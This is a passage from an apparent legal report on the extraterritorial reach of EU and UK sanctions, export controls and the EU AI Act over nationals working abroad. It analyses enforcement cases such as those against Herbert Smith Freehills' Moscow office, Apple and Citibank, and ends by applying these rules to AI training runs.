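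- In Latvia the Kurzeme District Court sentenced Valentins Rozencovs, a Latvian citizen who edited Sputnik's Latvian branch, to two years. He could appeal.
- In Estonia a court gave Svetlana Burtseva, an Estonian citizen who worked for the group, six years for treason and a sanctions offence. The sanctions offence accounted for two of those years, and the Tallinn appeal court upheld the conviction, as Duane Morris' *Estonia* reports.

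Under this argument and the nationality clause, any EU citizen who did an ordinary job for the group in Moscow would be committing a crime. Prosecutors would not need to show that the employee had moved money or goods, and they might find much of their evidence in the employer's publications.

Kasems's case did not test that conclusion. He spent almost four months in custody, then admitted to supporting Russia's activities against Latvia and was fined €15,500. President Edgars Rinkēvičs complained that penalties in national security cases were "too mild" and asked the prosecutor general to explain, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia*. Meduza's *Sputnik Lithuania editor-in-chief flees Latvia after being released from prison* (2023) reports that Kasems was back in Russia by late July 2023. Latvian law still applies to him there, but Latvia would have to wait for him to return before enforcing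 it.

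## UK sanctions on UK persons abroad, 2018 to 2026

Until the end of 2020 Britain enforced EU sanctions, including their nationality clause, much as the member states did. It then replaced them with its own sanctions under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. The Act lets ministers make separate regulations for each regime, such as the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019. A nationality clause in the Act sets the limits for all of these regulations.

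### Section 21 and the regulations

The clause is section 21 of the Act, headed *Extra-territorial application*. It allows sanctions regulations to cover:

- conduct by anyone in the UK or its territorial sea;
- conduct elsewhere, "but only if the conduct is by a United Kingdom person".

A UK person is a UK national or a body incorporated or constituted under the law of any part of the UK. The Act uses the same wide list of nationals as the weapons laws of 1996 and 2001, including British Nationals (Overseas). In 2020 the government estimated that about 2.9 million people from Hong Kong had this status. A Hong Kong bank clerk with this status must therefore follow British sanctions at work, even if she has never visited Britain.

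As under the 2001 Act, companies from the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the overseas territories are not UK persons unless the government adds them. Those places apply British sanctions to their own companies through separate legislation, so a Cayman Islands company is not entirely exempt.

Section 21 also prevents ministers from using the Act to stop a Turkish company trading with Russia from Istanbul, even if a British company owns it. If they tried, a court could strike down that part of the regulations. A British government that wanted to cover foreign subsidiaries would have to ask Parliament to change the Act, whereas the EU's Council can rewrite the guidelines behind its own jurisdiction clause.

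The Act allows ministers to cover conduct abroad, but the regulations must do so expressly. Regulation 3 of the Russia regulations provides that a UK person can breach a prohibition through conduct wholly or partly outside the UK. Regulations for other regimes contain nearly identical wording. Without it, a ban on paying a designated person would probably not apply to payments made outside the UK.

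### The presumption against reach abroad

The leading recent case on the presumption that British statutes do not apply abroad arose from a Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigation into suspected bribery involving the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company. In 2017, SFO officials met KBR executives in London and handed one of them a notice requiring the parent company to produce documents it held in the United States.

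The SFO relied on section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987. Failure to produce the documents is a crime under that section, as the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021) explains. The section does not mention foreign companies, but a lower court had upheld the notice because it found a "sufficient connection" between KBR and the UK.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. KBR had never carried on business in the UK and had no office there, so the presumption applied, and nothing in the section's wording displaced it. The judges also noted that the UK has arrangements with other countries for obtaining evidence, as Covington's *UK Supreme Court Limits the Reach of the SFO's Investigatory Powers* (2021) explains. They rejected the "sufficient connection" test because it would have required adding words Parliament had not used.

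The judgment gives British companies much less protection. Morrison & Foerster's *Serious Fraud Office Document Requests Not Effective Against Non-UK Companies* (2021) predicts that the SFO will continue to demand documents that British companies store on foreign servers or in foreign offices. Otherwise a company could defeat an investigation by sending its files overseas.

Section 21 displaces the presumption that UK law does not apply abroad, but only for UK persons. This affects investigations as well as prohibitions. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, can demand information under the regulations, and refusing is an offence. It could use this power on the Moscow office of a British company, but it would probably need the Turkish authorities' help to obtain the records of a Turkish trader with no presence in Britain.

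### What counts as a UK nexus

OFSI describes its own authority more loosely than the Act does. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, last updated in February 2026, states that a breach need not occur in the UK and that "there simply has to be a connection to the UK", which it calls a UK nexus. It gives these examples:

- a UK company working overseas;
- a transaction that uses clearing services in the UK;
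- action overseas that someone directs from within the UK;
- action by a UK company's local subsidiary, depending on how the group is governed;
- financial products or insurance bought on UK markets but held or used overseas.

The first example concerns a UK person, and the next two involve conduct in the UK. Section 21 is harder to apply to the subsidiary, because OFSI would have to show that the British parent took part in the breach or that the subsidiary did something in the UK. Similarly, a London insurer that pays a claim to a designated shipowner acts in the UK, but a foreign shipowner does not obviously act in the UK by relying on a London policy in the Black Sea.

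Guidance cannot extend an Act of Parliament, so if someone challenged OFSI for relying on a weak connection to the UK, a court would ask whether a UK person had acted or whether the conduct took place in the UK. A test that required only some link to the UK would look much like the one the Supreme Court rejected in KBR's case.

### Civil penalties without fault

A UK person who breaches financial sanctions can be imprisoned for up to seven years or given a civil penalty. A criminal court must be sure that the accused knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching the sanctions. Until June 2022 the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) had to prove the same thing before imposing a civil penalty, but only on the balance of probabilities.

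Parliament removed that requirement after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For breaches on or after 15 June 2022, OFSI only has to show that the breach probably happened. If a British accountant in Dubai pays an invoice from a supplier that a designated person secretly owns, and she had no reason to suspect it, she has committed no crime, but OFSI could still penalise her. In practice, it would count her lack of suspicion in her favour and might send her a private warning or take no action. Under EU law, Article 10 of the Russia regulations would protect her from liability.

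The maximum penalty is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. OFSI can also penalise a director or manager if the company's breach took place with that person's consent or connivance, or resulted from their neglect. A Russian finance director working in Moscow for a British company could use the reasoning in KBR's case to argue that this power does not cover her.

Four bodies share the work of enforcement, according to the government's page *Sanctions enforcement action* (2025):

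| Body | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| OFSI | Financial sanctions and the cap on the price of Russian oil, through civil penalties |
| National Crime Agency | Financial and transport sanctions, through criminal investigation |
| Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI) | Trade sanctions on services, and on goods that do not cross the UK border, through civil penalties |
| HMRC | Trade sanctions that fall within its work as the customs authority |

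The case of a British engineer who services banned equipment in Dubai fits OTSI's responsibilities most closely. OTSI opened only in October 2024, so most published cases come from OFSI and HMRC.

#### The changes of 2026

OFSI reformed its penalties on 9 February 2026. It now grades cases by four levels of seriousness and offers three discounts. A company can get up to 30% off for reporting its own breach and co-operating, where the old rules allowed up to 50% for disclosure. It can get 20% off for agreeing a settlement and giving up its right to appeal, and up to another 20% for investigating itself and giving OFSI a full account early. OFSI does not offer this last discount to individuals, because it doubts that people can investigate themselves independently.

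OFSI can now impose fixed penalties of £5,000 or £10,000 for failures to report or supply information and for some licensing offences. It also wants to raise the maximum penalty for other breaches to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is greater. That change needs legislation (K&L Gates, *OFSI Announces Major Reforms to Enforcement Process Following Consultation*, 2026), and OFSI was still applying the old limit in August 2026.

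### Herbert Smith Freehills in Moscow

The clearest British example of a penalty for conduct abroad concerns the Moscow office of Herbert Smith Freehills (HSF), a London law firm. The office belonged to a separate partnership, Herbert Smith Freehills CIS LLP. Because that partnership was incorporated in the UK, it was a UK person, even though it worked in Russia and its Moscow finance team could approve payments without asking London.

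In March 2022 the London firm decided to leave Russia. It closed the office on 31 May. During the last week the Moscow staff made six payments, which OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2025) describes in detail:

| Date | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | To Sberbank, to clear an overdraft that the bank's own fee had caused | £39.71 |
| 26 May | Three payments to Sovcombank Life for staff life insurance | £3,903.76 |
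| 27 May | Redundancy pay into a former employee's Sberbank account | £13,216.32 |
| 31 May | To a local firm that was taking over the office lease, through its Alfa-Bank account | £3,915,232.31 |

Britain had designated Sberbank, Sovcombank and Alfa-Bank. The employee and the local firm were not on the sanctions list, but OFSI treats a payment into an account at a designated bank as making funds available to the bank. The six payments totalled £3,932,392.10, and the last one accounted for more than 99% of that sum.

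A senior member of staff had realised in March that Sovcombank was under sanctions, but nobody properly checked who owned its insurance company. The office relied on an informal answer from London and wrongly concluded that it could pay the invoices. Nobody adequately checked the employee's bank before the redundancy payment was made.

The lease payment should have gone to the local firm's account at Raiffeisenbank, which was not under sanctions. Two months earlier, the head of financial crime in London had written to senior staff in Moscow, "We should not pay any funds into an Alfa-Bank bank account." On the office's last day, hurrying to finish before the banks closed, the finance staff skipped their own screening and used the wrong account. They noticed within hours and asked the local firm to move the money, which it did. OFSI gave no credit for this because the local firm, not HSF Moscow,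 had moved the money.

All six payments took place before 15 June 2022, so OFSI still had to consider what the office knew. OFSI found no intention to breach the sanctions and no actual knowledge of a breach, but decided the staff had reasonable cause to suspect one. It also thought HSF should have closed the office in a more orderly way, though it gave some credit for the decision to leave Russia.

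OFSI could have fined HSF Moscow up to £1,966,196.05. It set the penalty at £930,000, then halved it to £465,000 because the London firm had reported the breaches promptly and in full on HSF Moscow's behalf. OFSI imposed the penalty on 11 November 2024. The London firm asked for a ministerial review in December, and the minister delegated it to a senior Treasury official who had not worked on the case. In February 2025 the official upheld both the decision and the amount. On 14 March the London firm agreed to pay on behalf of HSF Moscow, although OFSI had made no finding against the London firm.

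OFSI had authority over HSF Moscow because the company was incorporated in the UK. OFSI described it as "a UK incorporated company operating in Russia" and did not rely on any act in Britain. If HSF Moscow had been a Russian company, OFSI would have needed to show that HSF's London office took part in the payments. That would have been difficult for the lease payment, which went against the London office's instructions.

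Enforcement was easier than one might expect for conduct in Moscow. The evidence came from HSF's own investigation, and the Moscow office had been closed for more than two years by the time OFSI acted. OFSI could collect because HSF, which had a reputation to protect and a professional regulator in London, was willing to pay. A small British company that operated only in Moscow would have had less reason to report itself and might have had no assets in Britain for OFSI to collect.

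### Four other companies and their links to the UK

Other recent cases also involve payments or goods abroad, but the companies had different links to the UK.

| Company | Breach | Amount paid | Basis for jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorcon | 79 payments for its Moscow office | £152,750 | Incorporation, with approval of the payments in the UK |
| Apple Distribution International | Two payments to a Russian app developer | £390,000 | Territory, through a UK bank account |
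| Citibank | 970 payments through its London branch | £4,732,830.58 | Territory, though OFSI did not discuss the point |
| Illumina Cambridge | Part in a supply of goods between two foreign companies | £7,438,840.13 | Probably incorporation, and perhaps also territory |

Colorcon, a British company that supplies the drug industry, belongs to an American group. Its Moscow office, unlike HSF Moscow, was not a separate legal entity, so the British company was directly responsible for it. From March to December 2022, the office paid salaries and small bills into accounts at designated Russian banks. A general licence, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions, covered 44 of the 123 payments, and the other 79 were breaches.

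OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2025) on Colorcon records that a Russian bookkeeper entered each payment and that signatories in the UK then confirmed it. OFSI could have relied on the signatories' conduct in Britain, but it pointed out that sanctions apply to British companies wherever they act, "including their overseas offices". On that view, sanctions would have applied even if the signatories had been in Moscow.

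#### Apple's bank account

Apple Distribution International is an Irish company that pays developers for sales on the App Store. In June and July 2022 it paid £635,618.75 to Okko, a Russian streaming service, from a UK bank account. The company was not a UK person, so OFSI had jurisdiction only if some of the conduct took place in the UK.

Apple's Irish company ordered the first payment on 6 June, when no designated person owned Okko. On 29 June Britain designated Okko's owner, JSC New Opportunities, and the bank released the money shortly afterwards. The order was lawful when the company gave it, so OFSI relied mainly on the company's failure to cancel the payments. OFSI wrote in *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) that this failure "amounted to conduct in the UK". Section 21 supports part of this argument because it defines conduct to include omissions.

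The Act does not specify where an omission takes place. Apple's Irish company controlled the account from outside Britain, so its failure to act arguably took place in Ireland. OFSI treated the failure as occurring in Britain, presumably because the account was there and a cancellation would have taken effect there. No tribunal has tested this reading, because the company settled and gave up its right to appeal.

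Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches* describes the case as the first in which OFSI claimed jurisdiction over a foreign company because it used a British bank account. The law firm compares this claim to the long-standing American practice of penalising foreigners who cause Americans to break sanctions. The two are similar, but British jurisdiction still requires conduct in Britain by the foreign company itself.

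OFSI also fined Deutsche Bank's London branch £165,000 for two payments made in the same months, according to Duane Morris' *OFSI fines bank £165,000 for processing transfers to an entity*. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) suggests that the two penalties concerned the same transactions, though OFSI has not confirmed this. If so, OFSI penalised both the foreign customer that ordered the payments and the branch that processed them.

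#### Citibank's London branch

Citibank is an American company, so its London branch is not a UK person. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) on Citibank does not argue for jurisdiction, presumably because a bank that processes payments in London plainly acts in the UK.

Most of the 970 payments dated from the months after Russia's invasion, when new designations arrived faster than staff could check them. In one group of these payments, Citibank's screening software failed to match "Sovcomflot", a designated shipping company, with "PAO Sovcomflot", which adds the Russian abbreviation for a public company. The bank therefore left accounts open for 29 of the subsidiaries and other companies that Sovcomflot controlled.

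Another group of 14 payments, worth about £4 million, went between companies that a designated Russian owned or controlled. Citibank's systems screened the payments before adding the London branch to the chain of banks, and staff did not notice that this created a UK nexus. A payment between foreigners can therefore come under UK sanctions because a computer routes it through London.

#### Illumina and goods that never reached Britain

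Illumina Cambridge is the British subsidiary of an American gene-sequencing company. Between July 2022 and January 2023 it took part in supplying sanctioned goods from one foreign company in its group to another, for export to Russia and other countries. None of the goods were shipped from the UK. HMRC's *Agreed compound settlements for strategic export and sanction offences* (2026) also states that companies must check UK sanctions even if the goods are not sanctioned in the country they are made in or exported from.

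HMRC does not say where Illumina's staff worked on these sales. If they worked in Cambridge, the UK could have based its jurisdiction on territory alone. The company's incorporation in the UK would have been a sufficient basis wherever they worked.

Illumina's payment was a compound settlement, which a business pays to avoid prosecution, not an OFSI penalty. HMRC normally offers one only to a business that reported itself and did not mean to break the rules. Between August 2022 and May 2025 the government published eight such settlements for sanctions breaches. All eight concerned exports of goods, and together they came to about £2.5 million. Illumina paid nearly three times that total. In another case published in June 2026, Petrofac Facilities Management paid £569,157 after supplying industrial goods and technical assistance to people connected to Russia while it closed its business there.

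### The arms dealers David Greenhalgh and Christos Farmakis

Courts imposed the longest sentences for trade abroad under the older arms-trade controls. On 23 September 2026 a judge at Southwark Crown Court sentenced David Greenhalgh, a British arms broker, and Christos Farmakis, his Greek business partner, to 16 years each. Between 2009 and 2016 they had arranged or tried to arrange arms deals for countries under embargo. The weapons came from former Soviet states and eastern Europe, and included fighter jets, tanks, missiles and assault rifles. According to Reuters' *UK arms broker jailed for 16 years* (2026), only one charge concerned weapons the pair had delivered, a missile system for South Sudan. The others concerned deals they had promoted but not completed.

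Greenhalgh lived in Croydon, in south London, and owned Airservices, a group of companies with businesses in the UK, Greece, North Macedonia, Hong Kong and South Sudan. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two men convicted of illegal international arms trafficking in landmark UK prosecution* (2026) reports that he used the foreign ones for what he called "sensitive projects". The embargo rule applied to Greenhalgh personally as well as to companies. HMRC's *Arms dealer guilty of illegal weapons deals* states that, as a UK national, he had to follow British trade controls wherever he did business. If only the company's nationality had mattered, using foreign companies might have kept the deals outside British law.

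Farmakis was not a UK person and had no such duty abroad, so the case against him must have depended on what he did in Britain. He worked in London as a business adviser for Greater London Enterprise, a company funded by the London boroughs, and negotiated arms deals through a company registered in Cyprus. Investigators learned of the deals after his work email account forwarded a message to his boss.

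HMRC emphasised nationality more in Greenhalgh's case than the authorities had with earlier brokers such as Gary Hyde. But the conviction does not show that nationality was necessary, because Greenhalgh lived in London and the public accounts do not separate his work there from his work abroad.

The court reached 16 years by imposing consecutive terms of nine and seven years on two of the charges. According to Duane Morris' *UK*, the judge treated the use of foreign companies and banks to hide the deals as an aggravating factor, along with bribes for false end-user certificates, the documents that name a weapon's final recipient. The offshore structure did not keep Greenhalgh outside British law, and its use therefore contributed to a longer sentence.

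Farmakis has not begun his sentence. The court tried him in his absence, and HMRC believes he is in Greece. Since Brexit, Britain cannot use the European arrest warrant, and the agreement that replaced it lets EU states refuse to hand over their own citizens.

### British citizens who live abroad

Greenhalgh acted abroad but lived in Britain, so a British citizen who both lives and works abroad would be a better test of section 21. OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists 18 public decisions from January 2019 to March 2026, all concerning companies or other organisations. OFSI imposed penalties in 15, totalling about £22.3 million, and published the other three breaches without a fine. Standard Chartered Bank's penalties in 2020 made up £20.47 million of that total.

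OFSI's penalties since then also fit this pattern. Besides penalising Citibank and Deutsche Bank, it imposed a penalty of £1,000,920.59 on Sabre Global Technologies, a British-registered travel technology company (OFSI, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, 2026).

Individuals have faced criminal prosecution instead. In April 2025 a London court sentenced Dmitrii Ovsiannikov to 40 months in prison, in the first trial for breaches of the Russia regulations. Ovsiannikov was a designated person whom Russia had appointed governor of Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. He also held British citizenship, but prosecutors could have brought the case against a person of any nationality, because it concerned money and a car he received in London, where he had moved.

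Britain has also put one of its own citizens abroad on the sanctions list. Graham Phillips, a British video blogger, worked in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine and published an interview with a British prisoner of war. The government designated him in July 2022, and the High Court rejected his challenge in January 2024. The government can designate someone without proving a crime or bringing them to court. But designation is a response to a person's conduct rather than a penalty for breaching sanctions, and the government can use it against foreigners too.

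A case against a British expatriate could easily be missing from the public record. OFSI has worked on more than 1,400 cases since 2021, according to WilmerHale, and it resolves many breaches with private warnings. Until June 2026, HMRC did not name the businesses that paid compound settlements.

Such cases are also likely to be rare for practical reasons. HSF, Colorcon, Apple's Irish company, Illumina and Petrofac all reported themselves, and Citibank reported most of its breaches. These companies have banks, auditors and shareholders who may discover a breach, and reporting first earns them a large discount on the penalty. A salaried engineer in Dubai has less to gain from reporting and may reasonably expect that the UK authorities will not find out.

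If OFSI did find out, most of the evidence would probably belong to her employer. Since KBR's case, British investigators cannot simply order a foreign company with no British presence to hand over evidence. OFSI could impose a penalty without arresting her, but it would struggle to collect the money if she had no property in Britain, because courts rarely enforce another country's penalties.

Some of this may change under OFSI's strategy for 2026 to 2029, which commits it to starting more cases from intelligence instead of a company's own report, beginning in 2027. The intelligence could come from foreign partners, including the American sanctions office, and might identify people who would never report themselves. OFSI also aims to decide 90% of new investigations within 18 months. In the Apple case, more than three years passed between the company's report and the penalty.

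## What sanctions, export controls and AI law reach today, 2024 to 2026

The nationality clause in EU sanctions already applies to some AI work. Since 25 November 2025, the sanctions have generally prohibited EU citizens anywhere in the world from giving a Russian company access to an AI model or renting it the chips to train one. That ban depends on the customer. Export controls depend on the item and its use, and the EU's AI Act depends mainly on where a developer offers its model. None of these laws covers a training run abroad simply because a European citizen or company carries it out.

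### The EU ban on AI services for Russia

The Council adopted the ban on 23 October 2025, when it rewrote Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the services article. One new point bans AI services that consist of "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and inference means running a model to get answers. Another point bans high-performance computing and quantum computing services, expressly including access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. According to Recital 22 of the Council of the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2025/2033 del Consejo* (2025), the Spanish text of the amending regulation, these services help Russia improve its technological capabilities.

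The published answers of the European Commission give examples of what a provider may no longer offer:

- a hosted model that writes text or code, translates, or makes images;
- a platform on which the customer trains, adapts or runs its own model;
- rented servers with GPUs or similar chips;
- time on a supercomputer.

Server rental had been a gap in the sanctions. An earlier ban covered IT consultancy, but the Commission does not generally count cloud services as consultancy. A European cloud company could therefore have rented a Russian company enough chips for a large training run, as long as it gave no advice and supplied no banned software.

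Article 5n also bans brokering, technical assistance and finance connected with these services. A Dutch consultant in Dubai is therefore barred from finding spare GPUs in Malaysia for a Moscow bank, even if she owns no chips and does no work on the bank's model.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a model's weights, the numbers set during training that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. In all the Commission's examples, the provider hosts the model or supplies the computing. A private sale of weights to a Russian company would probably still count as giving it "access". Publishing weights for anyone to download is harder to describe as a service to a Russian company.

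#### Which customers count as Russian

The ban covers use by the Russian government and organisations established in Russia, but not by private individuals. For example, a student in Kazan may pay a French company for a chatbot, but her university may not.

A Russian company's foreign branches count as Russian, but its foreign subsidiaries do not, unless the service is actually for the parent's benefit. A Russian company's Kazakh subsidiary could therefore rent European GPUs to forecast its own sales in Almaty, but not to train a model for headquarters in Moscow. A cloud company may find it hard to tell these two uses apart, because it sees how many chips the customer uses but may not know what the model is for.

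#### Exceptions and licences

The Council gave companies about a month's notice and no extra time to complete existing contracts. The exemption for EU citizens who lived in Russia before the full-scale invasion and work for Western-owned companies also applies here. Otherwise the provider needs authorisation from a national authority, which must find the service necessary for one of the purposes in the article. These include humanitarian work, support for democracy and human rights, the safety of critical infrastructure, civil nuclear energy, and the internal needs of Western-owned companies in Russia.

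Under one of the Council's grounds for authorisation, an authority may allow AI and computing services that Russian citizens strictly need in order to contribute to international open-source projects.

#### EU citizens at foreign AI companies

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi rents out GPUs, and a Russian retailer wants to use them to train a model that predicts demand for groceries. EU law allows the company to accept the order and an Indian employee to negotiate the contract. The company's Spanish sales manager cannot legally negotiate it, because the nationality clause applies the ban to him personally.

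If the customer is instead an Emirati company that wants to train a model capable of designing dangerous viruses, the ban does not apply, because the customer is not Russian. The Spanish manager may sell it any number of GPUs unless another law prevents him. The nationality clause is well suited to controlling what Europeans do for AI companies abroad, but the Council has attached it to a rule that takes no account of how capable or dangerous a model is.

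#### The packages of 2026

The Council's April 2026 sanctions package extended Article 5n to another computing service by banning managed cybersecurity services for Russian organisations, according to DLA Piper's *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia* (2026). The package also restricted exports to a whole third country for the first time, stopping EU exporters from sending certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyzstan's imports of these goods from the EU had risen so sharply that the Council suspected traders of passing them on to Russia.

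One rule in the July package resembles an AI reporting duty more closely than the services ban does. *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU nationals, residents and companies must now notify their national authority immediately when they sell a liquefied natural gas tanker to a buyer outside the EU, whether or not the buyer has any known link with Russia. The duty depends on the kind of ship, and for now it only requires sellers to provide information. The Council may later ban sales to Russia and require safeguards for other sales.

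In the same package, the Council gave itself the power to ban dealings with all cryptocurrency platforms in a country that persistently lets them undermine the sanctions. EU citizens who already live in that country when the Council lists it may continue to use those platforms. The Council has not yet listed any country.

The Commission proposed a further sanctions package on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reports that the package would bar EU nationals from continuing to serve on the governing bodies of companies in Russia. The existing ban covers mainly state-controlled companies. If the Council adopts the proposal as reported, an EU national could no longer sit on the board of a private Russian AI developer, regardless of what its models can do.

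#### The British position

Britain did not copy the EU's ban on AI services when the Council adopted it, but its Russia regulations have banned IT consultancy and design services since December 2022 and some business and industrial software since April 2025. A British engineer in Dubai is therefore barred from designing a training system for a Russian company. The bans less clearly cover selling that company access to a finished model.

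British services bans cover a wider group of customers in one respect. They generally prohibit services to anyone "connected with Russia", which includes individuals who live or are located there as well as Russian companies.

### AI on the export control lists

The EU's technical assistance rule applies only to help connected with a listed item, so whether AI is on a control list matters to engineers as well as exporters. In November 2025, the EU added quantum computers, more equipment for making advanced chips, and some advanced computing circuits to its list, but not AI models or their weights. Britain had added quantum computers and certain chip technology to its own list in April 2024, also without listing models or weights.

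The United States went further in January 2025, when it announced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of the most advanced AI models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply.

A model might still fall under an existing entry because of what it contains. The lists cover technical information needed to develop or produce listed goods. If a company fine-tuned a model on confidential centrifuge designs, and the model could reproduce them, sending its weights abroad could amount to exporting the designs. This argument would not apply to a model trained on public documents, because the lists exempt most information in the public domain.

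#### Chips and servers

No simple rule puts all AI training chips on or off the lists. One entry on both lists covers computers that exceed a certain speed when calculating with 64-bit numbers, a precision physicists and engineers need for simulations. AI developers mostly train models with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which take less time and memory. Some AI servers exceed the threshold because their makers also designed the chips for scientific work. Others may fall below it although they train AI models faster, because their makers gave up 64-bit speed for AI performance.

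The EU and the UK can control the export of listed servers. A company that ships one from Rotterdam to Abu Dhabi needs a licence, which the Dutch authorities can refuse or grant with conditions on use. This gives European governments some influence over an offshore training run before it starts. But most advanced AI chips are made in Asia, and manufacturers can ship them directly to the Gulf. Chips sent that way never pass through EU or UK territory, so European export licensing does not apply to them, even if the company that ordered them is French or British.

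#### What crosses the border during a run

Engineers who run an offshore data centre from Paris send it code, data and instructions. Sending software or technology abroad electronically can be an export, but ordinary training code is not on the EU's export-control list. Copying the trained weights back to France is an import.

Governments can require a licence for unlisted items in some weapons-related cases. Member states may also add their own controls for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for some advanced chip-making machines. A member state could use the same power to control the export of dangerous model weights, but that would not cover weights that a Dutch company created in Abu Dhabi and kept there. The technical assistance rule would not cover this case either, because training a commercial model is not one of the uses it applies to.

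### When the EU AI Act applies to a model trained abroad

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), comes closest to regulating frontier training. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These rules bind the "provider" that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

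"Placing on the market" means first making a model available in the EU for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. It doesn't matter where the provider trains the model, so an American company that trains in Texas and sells access in Germany has the same duties as a French company that trains near Paris.

Under the European Commission's (2025) July 2025 guidelines, a company can place a model on the market by, for example, offering it through an online connection, letting people download it, or building it into a chatbot. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly barring customers from distributing or using the model in the EU. If a Polish company nevertheless builds that model into an app and sells the app in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider.

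| Offshore training run | Do the Act's duties for model providers apply? |
|---|---|
| An American company trains in Texas and sells access in Germany | Yes |
| A French company trains in Abu Dhabi and sells access in France | Yes |
| A French company trains in Abu Dhabi and sells access only in Asia | No |
| A French company trains in Abu Dhabi and only tests the model there | No |
| A Chinese developer excludes the EU, but a Polish company builds its model into an app for the EU | Yes, to the Polish company |
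| A developer trains a model abroad solely for an army | No |

A nationality clause would make a difference in the third and fourth cases. The French company has its registered office in the EU, and its directors and engineers may all be EU citizens, but the Act gives them no duties as model providers because they have not offered the model in the EU.

The Act also has a broader rule for AI systems, the finished products that people use. It covers a foreign company if people in the EU use what its system produces. Suppose an employer in Madrid sends job applications to a company in Abu Dhabi, whose system ranks the candidates and sends back the results. The company may have duties for that system even though it never supplied the software to anyone in Spain. The rule does not cover a system whose output is used only in the Gulf.

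#### Research and internal use

The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. It also excludes models created and used solely for scientific research. A company may therefore train a very large model and experiment on it for months before the duties apply in full. These exclusions make sense for a university laboratory, but they also benefit a developer whose unreleased model is more dangerous than any model on the market.

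The position is less certain if a developer keeps a model in-house but uses it for real work. The Act's articles cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, but they contain no equivalent provision for general-purpose models. Recital 97 in the Act's preamble is meant to fill this gap. It exempts models used only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

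A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty missing from the articles. The European Commission considers that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model in processes that are essential to serving others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. On that reading, a bank's supplier could not avoid the rules by keeping its model on its own computers and sending only the results to customers in the EU.

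An AI developer that uses an unreleased model to write code and plan experiments is a harder case. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to the developer's other products, or rely on the recital's last sentence. The developer could answer that it is doing research and has not offered the model to anyone. If the developer does all this work outside the EU and sells nothing there, the Commission has little to rely on, even under a broad reading of the recital.

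#### The duty to notify

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

An annex to the Commission's guidelines sets out two ways to estimate the total. The first uses the hardware:

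*number of chips × running time × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved*

A developer using 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and averaging 40% of that speed, would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The second method estimates the number of operations from the model's design. For the most common type of model, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the threshold.

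Neither calculation depends on where the chips are. The Act counts the cumulative total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work between countries. Developers reserve chips long before a large run, so they usually know in advance how much computing they will use. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the amount before the main run begins and, if it is high enough, to notify the Commission then.

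This notification duty is the closest the Act comes to regulating a training run abroad while it is under way. A company training a model in Abu Dhabi for release in Europe may have to notify the Commission months before release. But the duty applies only to providers, which the Act defines as those who place a model on the EU market. A company that intends to sell only in Asia therefore has no duty to notify, and one that has not decided where to sell can argue that it has no duty yet.

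#### Duties and penalties

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, although some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require permission for a training run, whatever its size.

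These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

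Access to the EU market makes these powers useful against foreign companies. Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they release a model. A company that ignores the Commission may lose its European customers, even if it has no office or property that the EU can seize. The threat is much weaker against a company with no European customers.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems and ban AI tools that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, as Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules* reports. Neither change makes the Act apply to a model because of its developer's nationality.

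#### Copyright and training abroad

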